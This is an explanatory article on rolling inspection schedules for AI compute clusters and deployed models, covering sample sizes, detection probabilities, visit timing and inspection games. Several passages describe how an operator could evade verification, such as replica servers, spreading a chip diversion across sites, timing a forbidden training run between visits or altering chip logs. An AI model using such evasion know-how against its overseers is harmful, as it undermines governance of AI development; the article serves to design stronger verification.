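# Rolling inspection schedules for AI compute clusters and deployed AI systems

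## What a rolling schedule is and what gets inspected

Under a rolling inspection schedule, inspectors check a different part of a large population of assets in each period, which keeps the whole population under verification without examining it all at once. Warehouses have long counted stock this way. Staff count a few shelves each week and correct the books as they go, so the warehouse does not have to close for a day to count everything. In AI, the assets to inspect are the specialised chips that train and run models, which sit in clusters inside data centres, and the models themselves once a company has put them into use.

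The prover, which must show compliance, may be a data-centre operator, an AI developer or a state. The verifier, which checks compliance, may be a regulator, an accredited auditor or an international body. The verifier looks for a breach, which is any condition or act that the rules forbid, such as reselling chips to a barred buyer or releasing a model that has not gone through the required tests.

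No public source describes a rolling inspection regime in operation for AI compute. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe on-site inspection as an established tool of US export control, but they consider it too costly for routine use and would reserve it for high-risk exports. Much of what follows therefore describes what inspectors could do rather than what they already do.

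### The alternatives

A verifier could check everything at once. This would give an accurate snapshot, and a prover could not present the same chips at two sites if inspectors were at both on the same day. But it would also require a very large inspectorate for a short time and disrupt every operator at once, and the findings would start to go out of date the next day.

For-cause inspection is the other extreme, in which inspectors visit only when they have a specific suspicion. Such visits cost little in total and focus on suspected violations, but they depend on someone noticing signs of a violation from outside. They also imply an accusation, which routine visits do not. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, rarely uses its right to special inspections, because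 states widely regard them as appropriate only when credible evidence of a violation already exists.

Continuous monitoring removes the gap between visits. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require its parties to accept constant on-site verification of chip use, through some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and resident inspectors. Its commentary gives the example of American meat producers, who may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and some of the equipment does not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates tamper-resistant metering on the chip as still needing research. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to detect what happens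 between visits.

A rolling schedule has that blind spot, but it relies on tools that inspectors already have. It can also be combined with other methods. Avellar and Grunewald would run automatic location checks continuously, use video inspections for periodic confirmation, and send people only to high-risk sites or where something looks wrong.

### The parts of a schedule

The population is the full set of assets that a schedule must keep verified, such as every declared cluster or every deployed model version. Inspectors can only select assets that are on a list. The first full count, which produces this list, is the baseline inventory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe how such a list would be built under an international agreement. Parties declare the chips they hold when they join, tracking from the factory adds new chips, and detection work looks for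 undeclared ones. The number of undeclared chips could be large. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

Existing government records are a poor substitute for a baseline. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, has quantities and buyers' names from licence applications and export filings. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, these records add up shipments over time and do not show what is in a given building today. The bureau already requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from one class of buyer, the Data Center Validated End Users, and could extend that requirement to others.

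Deciding what counts as one item is difficult for deployed models. One product name can cover several checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training). The same checkpoint can also behave quite differently with different instructions, tools or filters. A usable list has to name each checkpoint together with these settings.

Inspection then proceeds in rounds, periods such as a month or a quarter in which inspectors check part of the list. Suppose a country has 120 declared clusters and enough inspectors for ten visits a month. Under rotation, inspectors don't repeat a cluster until they have visited all 120. The cycle, the time needed to inspect every asset once, is twelve months. Under random redraw, they draw ten clusters from all 120 every month, so a cluster visited in March can be drawn again in April.

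Under rotation, an operator with something to hide knows after a visit in March that no routine visit will come until the next cycle. Random redraw never gives that assurance, but it also doesn't guarantee that every cluster is visited within a set period, and chance may leave some unvisited for well over a year. A third option, risk-weighted selection, is still random but gives better odds of selection to assets that matter more or look more suspect. Selection usually happens again inside the building, because a big site may hold tens of thousands of chips and inspectors will check only a sample.

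Between visits, the verifier needs some reason to believe that a checked asset has not changed. Nuclear inspectors get this from seals, cameras or logs, and call it continuity of knowledge. Whitlock gives the example of CANDU reactors, which are refuelled while running. Inspectors cannot access the fuel until it reaches the spent-fuel pool, so core monitors and bundle counters track it on the way there.

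For chips, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) takes the IAEA's tamper-evident seals as its main precedent, because inspectors can detect undeclared movement by examining a seal on their next visit. A seal on a server rack would show that the chips had not been moved, but not what they had computed. For software, Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) suggests a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, so inspectors can record the hash on the first visit and compare it with a new one on the next. Mittelsteadt was writing about military drones and similar machines, but a hash works just as well on a file of model weights.

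A schedule also needs a rule for what follows a finding. A chip missing from its rack may be out for repair, recorded under a mistyped number, or sold. Under the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the inspector's report records the discrepancy along with any explanation or corrective action, and can lead to a follow-up visit or affect licence renewal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that rules could also define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Without such a rule, a prover with a discrepancy to hide would do best to refuse inspectors entry.

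### Inspecting a compute cluster

Before inspectors visit a cluster, Avellar and Grunewald would have the operator send in the export licence, a statement of intended use, an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the visit. On site, the inspectors count the chips and compare the total with the declared one. They draw a random sample of serial numbers, ask to see those chips, and read the numbers off the devices. They also file time-stamped photographs of the equipment for the next inspectors.

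Inspectors who start from the list and look for each chip on it will notice missing chips but not extra ones. Baker therefore describes a search in the opposite direction. Inspectors pick chips they come across in the server rooms and look up their identifiers, walk through areas that supposedly hold none, and compare the building with its declared layout to look for hidden rooms. They also watch the exits so that no one can remove equipment before they reach it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds power accounting, which compares the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. A reading well above that level suggests undeclared machines.

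A matching serial number does not prove that the original server is still there. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already shipped abroad. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the people in the room, examine labels for tampering and physically probe the equipment to see that it works. Attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key, is a stronger test but takes more time, so they suggest using serial numbers for screening and attestation for confirmation. Where the rules rely on a feature inside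 the chip, such as a usage meter, inspectors must also make sure that nobody has modified the feature.

All this establishes which chips are present. To learn what the chips have been doing, inspectors have to read logs, and the tools for this are the weakest. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests requiring chips to keep activity logs, which inspectors would compare with the declared purpose. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for its arithmetic operations (FLOP), memory accesses and power use. But Ansari notes that engineers built these counters for debugging and that they can be accessed through firmware, so a determined operator might falsify them. Inspectors could cross-check the logs against cloud companies' billing records, which show chip-hours and hardware types, but the party being inspected often keeps those records too.

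### Inspecting a deployed model

For a deployed model, the inspector examines a running service and the files behind it, because the model has no serial number and copies of its weights may run on thousands of chips in several countries.

Inspectors first confirm which weights and settings are in use. A hash shows whether the stored file matches the version that passed the last inspection, but not whether that file is the one answering the public. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate goal, that of verifying that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed. One approach is to rerun a sample of the recorded work on physically secured chips and compare the results. The comparison has to allow for small differences even when the records are honest, because large models do not always compute in exactly the same way twice. Inspectors also need to check the settings: the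 model's standing instructions, the tools it can call, and how long it may compute before answering.

Inspectors next repeat the tests on which the earlier pass was based. They have to rely on the model's behaviour because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are inadequate for verification by other parties. Answers vary from run to run, so inspectors need to repeat each test enough times to separate a real shift from noise.

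The developer does not want to hand over the model's weights, and the examiner does not want to reveal the test questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points to confidential computing, a hardware feature of recent chips, as a possible solution. With it, both sides agree on the test code, each supplies its own private input, and neither learns anything except the final result. The board doubts that this protection would hold against every state-level attacker.

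Many developers place filters around a model to block dangerous requests. To assess these filters, an inspector has to test the model through the public service, because a test on the bare weights bypasses them. The inspector also has to test the weights directly to learn what the model can do once someone gets past the filters, which a test through the service may never reveal. Finally, the inspector has to confirm that the filters are on for every route by which customers reach the model.

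### Why a pass goes out of date

Passing an inspection shows the state of an asset on that day. Once chips have left the exporter's control, buyers can resell them, transfer them or build them into larger clusters, often through small resellers in many countries. An honest operator's inventory also changes, because chips fail and are replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. Operators can also change what chips are used for without moving them. A cluster that was answering customers' questions during the inspection can begin training a new model the same evening without any seal being broken.

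Models change even faster. A developer can swap the weights behind an unchanged product name overnight. With new tools, a model that previously only wrote text may be able to run code or operate a browser, and new software around it may let it carry out long tasks unattended. Ansari lists several ways capability can grow beyond what a training-compute threshold captures, including fine-tuning an existing model, enlarging it, and giving it more computing time per answer. Extra computing time doesn't change the weights, so the hash would still match. A passing result can become outdated even when the developer has changed nothing, if outsiders discover a new way around the filters.

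One response is trigger-based re-examination, in which an event such as a model update prompts a new examination regardless of the schedule. This suits changes that someone reports or can observe, but scheduled examinations are still worth keeping because some changes go unreported.

### How likely, and how soon

Mittelsteadt quotes a test for arms control from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, under which the verifier should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Applying this test to a rolling schedule requires evidence on two measures. Detection probability is the chance that inspectors find at least one sign of a breach within a stated time. Detection delay is the time from the start of the breach to its discovery.

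A schedule can be good at detecting stolen chips but bad at detecting prohibited training. Annual rotation has a good chance of exposing the theft of a large share of a cluster's chips, because the chips will still be missing when the inspectors arrive. But a prohibited training run of three months can begin and end between two visits, leaving the inspectors only the logs to examine.

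## Sampling theory: how many assets to inspect in each round

An inspectorate can calculate its detection probability before visiting a site, using formulas from food safety, plant quarantine, animal health and nuclear safeguards. For AI clusters, these formulas give calculated probabilities rather than observed detection rates.

Suppose a verifier has a list of 400 declared clusters, and the same 8 are in breach all year. Each quarter, inspectors pick 40 clusters at random to visit. Suppose also, for now, that they recognise every breach at the clusters they visit.

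### The chance of finding at least one breach

It is easiest to start with the chance of finding nothing. In a very large population with breach rate v, a randomly chosen cluster is clean with probability 1 − v, and n such clusters are all clean with probability (1 − v)^n. The chance of finding at least one breach is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − v)^n

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) uses this formula to plan its scheduled sampling. Solving it for the sample size gives n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − v). According to FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, if 1% of a population is in violation, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, and about 460 give a 99% chance.

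If 8 of the 400 clusters are in breach, the share in breach, v, is 8/400, or 0.02. The chance that a round of 40 inspections finds no breach is 0.98^40 = 0.446, so inspectors have a 55% chance of finding at least one.

That is slightly too low, because the formula treats the population as endless. On a real list, every clean cluster that inspectors cross off raises the share of breaches among the rest. The hypergeometric formula allows for this. With N clusters on the list, d of them in breach, and C(a, b) standing for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

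P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose 8 of 400 clusters are in breach and inspectors visit 40 at random each quarter. The chance of missing all eight is simpler to work out by hand if we follow the breaching clusters one at a time. The first escapes inspection with probability 360/400. If it does, the second escapes with probability 359/399, and so on down to 353/393 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives a 0.427 probability that all eight escape, so one round finds at least one breach with probability 57%. This is a hypergeometric calculation, which *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, recommends when the sample exceeds about 5% of the population, as it does here at 10%.

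Over a year of random redraw, inspectors find nothing only if they miss every breach in all four independent rounds. The chance of that is 0.427^4 = 0.033, so the yearly detection probability is about 97%. Under rotation, they visit 160 different clusters in the year. The chance that all eight breaches are among the 240 unvisited clusters is 240/400 × 239/399 × … × 233/393 = 0.016, so the yearly detection probability is about 98%.

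Rotation does better because under redraw inspectors revisit some clusters they have already seen. Four rounds of redraw cover about 138 different clusters on average, while four rounds of rotation cover 160. The gap widens when only one cluster is in breach. Redraw then has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9^4) of finding it within the year, and rotation has a 40% chance (160/400). Rotation reaches every cluster within ten quarters, whereas after ten quarters of redraw any given cluster has a 35% chance of never having been visited. These detection probabilities assume that the breach stays in one place, and an operator who can move it ahead of the inspectors is less likely to be caught.

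### One breach or many

With the same 40 visits a quarter, detection depends heavily on how many clusters are in breach:

| Clusters in breach | One round | One year, random redraw | One year, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 34.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 57.0% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 34.5% | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| 8 | 57.3% | 96.7% | 98.4% |

Each additional cluster in breach multiplies the probability that inspectors miss every breach by about 0.9 in a single round and by about 0.6 over a year of rotation. A rolling sample is therefore well suited to detecting widespread violations, such as many buyers reselling chips, but poorly suited to finding a single secret training site. To have a 95% chance of catching a lone breach in one round, inspectors would have to visit 380 of the 400 clusters.

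The number of breaches also determines how the sample must grow as the population grows. NAPPO gives an approximation for the sample needed to reach detection probability P:

n ≈ [1 − (1 − P)^(1/d)] × [N − (d − 1)/2]

Applied to clusters, with a target of 95% in one round, it gives these sample sizes:

| Clusters on the list | Visits needed if 2% are in breach | Visits needed if 8 are in breach |
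|---|---|---|
| 400 | 124 | 124 |
| 4,000 | 146 | 1,249 |
| 40,000 | 149 | 12,493 |

If a fixed 2% of the assets on the list are in breach, each visit has a 2% chance of landing on one, however long the list is. If the number of breaches is fixed instead, that chance falls as the list grows. With eight breaches among 4,000 assets, it is only 0.2%.

A rule that sets inspections as a fixed percentage is less likely to detect a given rate of violation in a small population than in a large one. Border inspectors, for example, commonly check 2% of each consignment. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) calculates that if 0.5% of the units carry a pest, this practice detects it 2% of the time in a consignment of 200 and 63% of the time in one of 10,000. If the number of infested units is fixed instead, the chance of detection is about the same at every consignment size. Similarly,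 a treaty that required visits to 10% of each country's clusters would be about as likely to find at least one of three bad sites in a country with few clusters as in a country with many, but it would be less likely to detect a given rate of violation in the country with few.

IAEA nuclear inspectors calculate how many items a state would have to falsify to obtain one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and size their sample to find at least one of the falsified items. They calculate the sample size with an approximate formula, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact calculation would reduce the sample by at most three items.

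For AI, the corresponding number would be how many clusters a prover needs for a forbidden training run. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous capability. If a run required four clusters instead of eight, the inspectors in the example would need 211 visits instead of 124 to keep their 95% chance of detection.

### When inspectors miss what they visit

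Inspectors can visit a breaching cluster and miss the breach. Let q be the probability that such a visit exposes it. For a large population, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − vq)^n. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for imperfect disease tests. For a short list, the exact calculation averages over the possible numbers of breaching clusters in the sample, and 1 − (1 − qn/N)^d is a good approximation.

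If q is one half, the chance of finding at least one of the eight breaches in a round drops from 57% to 34%. The chance over a year drops to 81% under redraw and 83% under rotation. For a lone breach, the yearly chance drops to 19% under redraw and 20% under rotation. Rotation's advantage for a lone breach nearly disappears because a repeat visit under redraw gives inspectors a second chance to find what they missed.

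These figures treat each visit as independent, which overstates the chance of detection. A disguise that fools one team will probably fool the next. The replica servers in the Super Micro indictment would have passed any number of visits by inspectors who only read serial numbers. If all eight operators use the same disguise and it works, the detection probability is zero whatever the sample size.

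A prover can also make a breach harder to notice at each site by spreading it across more clusters. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how IAEA analysts account for this. They consider cases ranging from a few items with large amounts missing to many items with a little missing from each, and report the lowest detection probability they find. For example, a prover that wants to divert 8,000 chips could take 1,000 from each of 8 clusters or 100 from each of 80. If inspectors always notice the larger gap but notice the smaller one only 5% of the time, spreading the diversion cuts one-round detection from 57% to 33%. If they notice the smaller gap 10% of the time, detection stays at about 56%. Spreading a breach helps the prover only if q, the chance that inspectors notice the gap at a cluster they inspect,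 falls faster than the number of breaching clusters rises. Inspectors therefore have reason to count chips carefully even at sites where a small discrepancy looks trivial.

Inspectors may also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag an honest cluster 5% of the time, 40 visits to honest clusters will produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time. Meletis and colleagues note that veterinary services usually follow up every positive test until they have confirmed or dismissed it, so they can leave false alarms out of the formula. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes another method, in which analysts tolerate a small number of positives, up to a set cut-off. Follow-up suits clusters better because a verifier needs to know which operator is at fault, but the extra visits must come out of the same staff budget.

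### What a clean round proves

Suppose inspectors visit 40 clusters and find no breaches. If the breach rate were 7.2%, they would get this result only 5% of the time, so they can use 7.2% as an upper bound on the rate. For n visits, the upper bound v solves (1 − v)^n = 0.05, which gives v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is a case of the general limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*.

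Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is approximately 3/n, or 7.5% here, which is known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

On a list of 400, the hypergeometric version lets inspectors conclude with 95% confidence after one clean round that there are at most 27 breaches. A clean year lowers that maximum to 7 under redraw and 5 under rotation, if the breaches last all year. The maximum never reaches zero while inspectors rely on a modest sample. If inspections are imperfect, the upper bound on the breach rate rises to 3/(nq), so when inspectors recognise only half the breaches they visit, one clean round is compatible with a breach rate of about 15%.

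The 95% is the chance that the round would have found a breach if the breach rate were at the upper bound. It is not the chance that the population is clean, which also depends on how likely breaches were before the inspection. Suppose the verifier initially saw a 20% chance that eight clusters were in breach and an 80% chance that none were. A clean round has probability 0.427 if eight are in breach and is certain if none are. By Bayes' theorem, a clean round lowers the chance that eight are in breach from 20% to (0.2 × 0.427) / (0.2 × 0.427 + 0.8), or just under 10%. A full year of rotation with no breaches found would lower it to 0.4%.

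New breaches can begin between rounds. If an honest population has a 5% chance of turning dishonest during the next quarter, that 10% rises to about 14% before the next round starts. Meletis and colleagues consider such rates almost impossible to estimate from data when past cases are rare, so an inspectorate would have to rely on judgement.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use such judgements. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people should state their prior beliefs openly, because a deliberately cautious upper bound can distort later decisions. A regulator who took 7.5% as the actual breach rate would prepare for 30 violations among the 400 clusters, when there may be none. Between rival states, though, the bound has a practical advantage because both sides can calculate 3/n, whereas they are unlikely to agree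 beforehand on how suspicious to be of each other.

### Strata and weights

So far every cluster has had the same odds of a visit. A verifier can instead sort the list into groups, called strata, and draw a separate sample from each. Suppose 40 of the clusters are large and 360 are small, and each large one holds nine times as many chips as a small one. With equal odds, inspectors would visit about 4 large and 36 small clusters a quarter, but the verifier might prefer 20 of each.

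| What is in breach | One round, equal odds | One round, 20 large and 20 small |
|---|---|---|
| One large cluster | 10% | 50% |
| Nine small clusters | 62% | 41% |
| One small cluster | 10% | 6% |

A prover who needs a large cluster's worth of chips will choose the option with the lower risk of discovery. If all clusters are equally likely to be inspected, that option is one large cluster, with a 10% risk per round. Under the 20–20 split, it is nine small clusters, with a 41% risk. The split therefore raises the prover's lowest possible risk about fourfold with the same number of visits.

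With this split, inspectors working in rotation return to each large cluster every second quarter, but they need eighteen quarters, or four and a half years, to get through the small ones. The chance of discovering a lone breach in a small cluster within a year falls from 40% to 22%. If small clusters come to matter more, because training takes less hardware or because operators learn to link distant sites, the split will be wrong, and the verifier will have few recent inspections of small clusters to reveal the problem.

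Baker and colleagues note that a verification system is about as good as its weakest part, since a rational prover chooses the route with the lowest chance of discovery. Combining routes can make discovery even less likely. Bevill and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical but realistic uranium enrichment plant with three strata. The hardest diversion to detect took about a fifth of its material from the depleted uranium and four-fifths from the enriched, and inspectors would have caught it only 11.2% of the time. The worst mixture is always at least as hard to detect as the worst diversion from a single stratum, so assessing a plan one stratum at a time can overstate its chance of detecting a diversion.

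A clean result from a stratified sample can clear the population as a whole without clearing each stratum. NAPPO gives the example of a consignment of two lots, one of 20,000 units and one of 40,000. Inspectors can split a 600-unit sample between them, 200 and 400, and draw a conclusion about the whole consignment. To clear each lot separately, they would need 600 units from each. Similarly, if the 400 clusters belonged to ten countries with 40 each, four visits per country would detect a breach in a country with two breaching clusters only 19% of the time.

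Risk-weighted selection gives suspect clusters a higher chance of inspection. Suppose 80 of the 400 clusters look suspect, as they might if their chips passed through small resellers, and inspectors make each of them three times as likely to be selected as any other cluster. With 40 visits, each suspect cluster has a 21% chance of selection and each of the others has a 7% chance. If all eight breaches are in suspect clusters, one round has an 85% chance of finding at least one. If the warning signs don't predict where breaches occur, the chance stays at 57%. If the prover knows the signs and keeps its breaches in clusters without them, the chance drops to 45%. The method therefore works best with signs that are hard to fake, such as a site's power draw.

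The European Food Safety Authority's *General guidelines for plant pest surveys* (2025) offer software that calculates sample sizes for risk-based surveys. According to Stevenson, such calculations require, among other things, an estimate of how much riskier each group is than the others. Plant and animal inspectors can base this on past findings, but inspectors of AI clusters would have none at first, so their initial estimates would be guesses. That is one reason to give every cluster some chance of a visit. Another is that inspectors who visit only suspicious sites may find more breaches but can't then estimate how common breaches are across all clusters, a limitation NAPPO warns about for targeted samples.

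Saving on travel has a similar drawback. If inspectors choose four operators at random and visit ten clusters belonging to each, they will usually learn less from the tenth visit than from the first, because clusters under one operator tend to be alike. Stevenson gives the standard correction, a "design effect" of 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of visits per operator and ρ measures how alike an operator's clusters are, from 0 to 1. With b at 10 and ρ at 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 40 visits provide about as much information as 14 independent ones.

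### Clusters missing from the list

Every formula above assumes that the list includes every cluster. If all eight breaches are in undeclared buildings, inspectors can visit all 400 listed clusters and find nothing. If four are on the list and four are off it, the chance of finding at least one in a round is 34.5%, the same as if there were only four breaches. A clean round therefore puts a bound on the breach rate only among listed clusters.

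NAPPO accepts that lists are sometimes imperfect and that "unmeasurable but hopefully small errors" follow. That is reasonable for crates of oranges, which are left off a list by accident, but a prover chooses what to list and has the most reason to omit clusters that are in breach. A developer can likewise run a model checkpoint that it never declared.

Outside evidence fills only some of the gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, in a search limited to large sites. They consider satellite images reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That threshold relies on one analysis, in which an image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or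 a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if the owner is actively hiding the site.

A verifier therefore has to divide its budget between visiting listed clusters and searching for unlisted ones. Suppose a prover has eight breaches, and there is a 50% chance that all of them are at unlisted clusters. A year of rotation would find a breach 98% of the time if the breaches were at listed clusters, so its overall chance of success is 49%. Doubling the number of visits could raise that to 50% at most, while halving the chance that the breaches are at unlisted clusters would raise it to 74%.

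## Timing theory: how often to return and whether to announce it

Once an inspectorate knows how many assets it can visit in a round, it has to decide how soon to return to each one and how much to tell the operator about the date. Regular visits suit accidental faults, but if the prover plans around the visits, the verifier has a reason to make their timing unpredictable.

### Faults that arise by chance

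Some breaches are accidents, such as when a usage meter stops recording or an engineer switches off a model's filter for a test and forgets to switch it back on. Because nobody timed these faults to avoid inspectors, the verifier only has to weigh the cost of visiting against the harm that builds up between visits.

Suppose such faults begin at a rate of λ per year, each one does d dollars of harm per year until inspectors find it, and a visit costs c. With a visit every T years, the verifier spends c/T a year on inspection. A fault is as likely to begin early in the interval as late, so on average it lasts T/2 before the next visit. The total yearly cost is

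c/T + λdT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λd/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/λd)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visit costs $50,000, a cluster develops a fault once in ten years (λ = 0.1), and an undetected fault does $4 million of harm a year (d). The best interval is then √(100,000/400,000) = 0.5 years, or six months. Visits cost $100,000 a year and undetected faults cost another $100,000, for a total of $200,000. Doubling the interval to a year or halving it to three months raises the total to $250,000, an increase of only 25%. This tolerance for error matters because nobody can measure d well for an AI system. If the estimate of d is four times too high, the verifier will visit twice as often as it should, which adds the same 25%.

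The formula assumes that faults are rare compared with visits and that each visit finds any fault present. If inspectors instead have an independent 50% chance of recognising a fault on each visit, the average fault lasts one and a half intervals rather than half an interval. The best interval in the example then falls from six months to about three and a half months.

More elaborate plans seem to gain little over inspecting at regular intervals. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reviews work on single components of ageing structures. In that work, inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the estimated probability of failure passed a fixed threshold, cost about as much as following a computed optimal plan.

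### A prover who plans around the visits

A predictable inspection schedule works badly because the operator can plan around it. If inspectors come on a known date each year, the operator can start a forbidden three-month training run the day after they leave and finish it before they return.

Now suppose visits still average one a year but are equally likely on any day, whatever happened before. The number of visits in a given three months then follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.25. The chance of no visit is e^(−0.25), or 78%, so inspectors catch the run in progress 22% of the time, and the operator cannot improve its odds by choosing when to start.

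The verifier needs 2.8 random visits a year for a 50% chance of visiting during a three-month run, and 12 for a 95% chance. Four visits a year on known dates, three months apart, would coincide with every such run but might not expose it, since an operator who knows the date can save its work, switch the chips to permitted work for the day, and resume afterwards. Random timing is therefore most useful where the gap between visits has to be longer than the shortest breach that matters, or where the prover can interrupt a breach for a visit.

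Lasting traces change the comparison, because if a run leaves records that inspectors can read later, they don't need to arrive while it is under way. The table gives the chance of detecting a three-month breach that begins just after a visit, assuming that inspectors recognise any trace that still exists.

| How long traces outlast the breach | Known annual date | Random dates, averaging one a year |
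|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 22% |
| 3 months | 0% | 39% |
| 1 year | 100% | 71% |
| 2 years | 100% | 89% |

If evidence of a violation lasts longer than the gap between visits, a known inspection date works better than an unpredictable one, because the next visit is certain to come while the evidence is still there. Missing chips are lasting evidence. An activity log is too, but only if the operator can't alter it, and a known date tells the operator how long they have to alter it.

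*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to curate documents and influence how its staff behave, making it harder for assessors working inside the company to see how systems run under ordinary conditions. The paper considers unannounced spot checks at random times, reviews at the developer's discretion, periodic reviews and reviews triggered by events. It suggests combining them, for example with periodic reviews as a baseline.

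Random dates and short notice are separate choices. A verifier may draw the date at random and then give two weeks' warning so that the operator can arrange escorts and paperwork. If the operator can end a breach and remove the evidence within those two weeks, the visit is no better at catching it than one whose date was known all along.

### Detection delay under fixed and random timing

Random timing increases detection delay. Three schedules that each average one visit a year can illustrate this for a breach that continues until inspectors find it. In the first, visits are exactly twelve months apart. In the second, each gap is a random length between 0 and 24 months. In the third, the chance of a visit is the same every day.

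| Schedule | Mean delay, fault begins by chance | Mean delay, breach begins just after a visit | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Random gap, 0–24 months | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Same chance every day | 12 months | 12 months | No limit |

For an accidental fault, the mean delay until the next visit is E[T²]/(2E[T]), where T is the gap between visits and E denotes an average. Any variation in the gaps raises this delay, because a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. If the chance of a visit is the same every day, the mean delay is double that of the fixed schedule, and a breach has a 14% chance of lasting more than two years and a 5% chance of lasting more than three.

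A prover who begins a breach just after a visit can expect an average of twelve months before the next one under all three schedules, but only the fixed schedule guarantees that the delay won't exceed a year. For a persistent breach, random timing never shortens the average delay and can lengthen it. The reason to use it is to catch breaches that would otherwise end before the inspectors arrived.

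A verifier can limit the long delays by keeping the daily chance of a visit constant and also requiring a visit whenever two years pass without one. In the example, this takes about 16% more visits. The prover still has no safe period, because the chance of a visit never falls below its usual level.

A constant chance of inspection is hard to staff, because random visits sometimes bunch together. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) shows how a scheduling program can come close to a constant chance with a fixed team. In its example, five inspectors are available each day, and each site should receive an inspection every five days on average. The program accepts a plan only if the gaps between visits at each site pass a statistical test for the exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant chance produces. Past visits are then almost no help in predicting the next one, as long as the plan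 stays secret. Random redraw has much the same effect with a fixed number of visits per round, as in the quarterly draw of 40 clusters from 400.

### Inspection games

The calculations so far fix the verifier's schedule and let the prover respond. In an inspection game, both sides choose, each anticipating the other's reasoning. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models a verifier with a limited number of inspections to spread over a set period or a series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a version in which the prover can count the visits and commits at most one violation. A visit catches a violation only if both happen in the same period.

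The smallest interesting case has two periods and one visit. The verifier scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the prover scores the opposite. The verifier's results depend on what the two sides do in the first period:

| First period | Prover complies | Prover violates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier visits | −1 | +1 |
| Verifier waits | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because the verifier has used its only visit, so the prover can safely violate the rules in the second period. The entry below it is 0 because the verifier still has its visit and will use it in the second period, so the prover complies.

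Suppose the verifier visits in the first period with probability p. If the prover complies in that period, the verifier's average score is −p. If the prover violates, it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The prover will pick whichever is worse for the verifier, so the verifier does best to make the two equal, which happens at p = 1/3. By similar reasoning, the prover violates in the first period with probability 1/3. The verifier's average score is then −1/3. The prover gets away with a violation four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and commits no violation four times in nine. If the verifier announced its period in advance, the prover would violate in the other one, and the verifier would score −1 every time.

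Von Stengel's general formula covers longer games. With twelve monthly periods and the same scoring, the verifier averages −0.85 with one visit, −0.55 with three and −0.18 with six. With a single visit, the verifier should choose each of the first eleven months with probability 1/13 and the last with probability 2/13. The last month needs a higher probability because by then the prover knows whether the visit has taken place and, if it has, can violate without risk.

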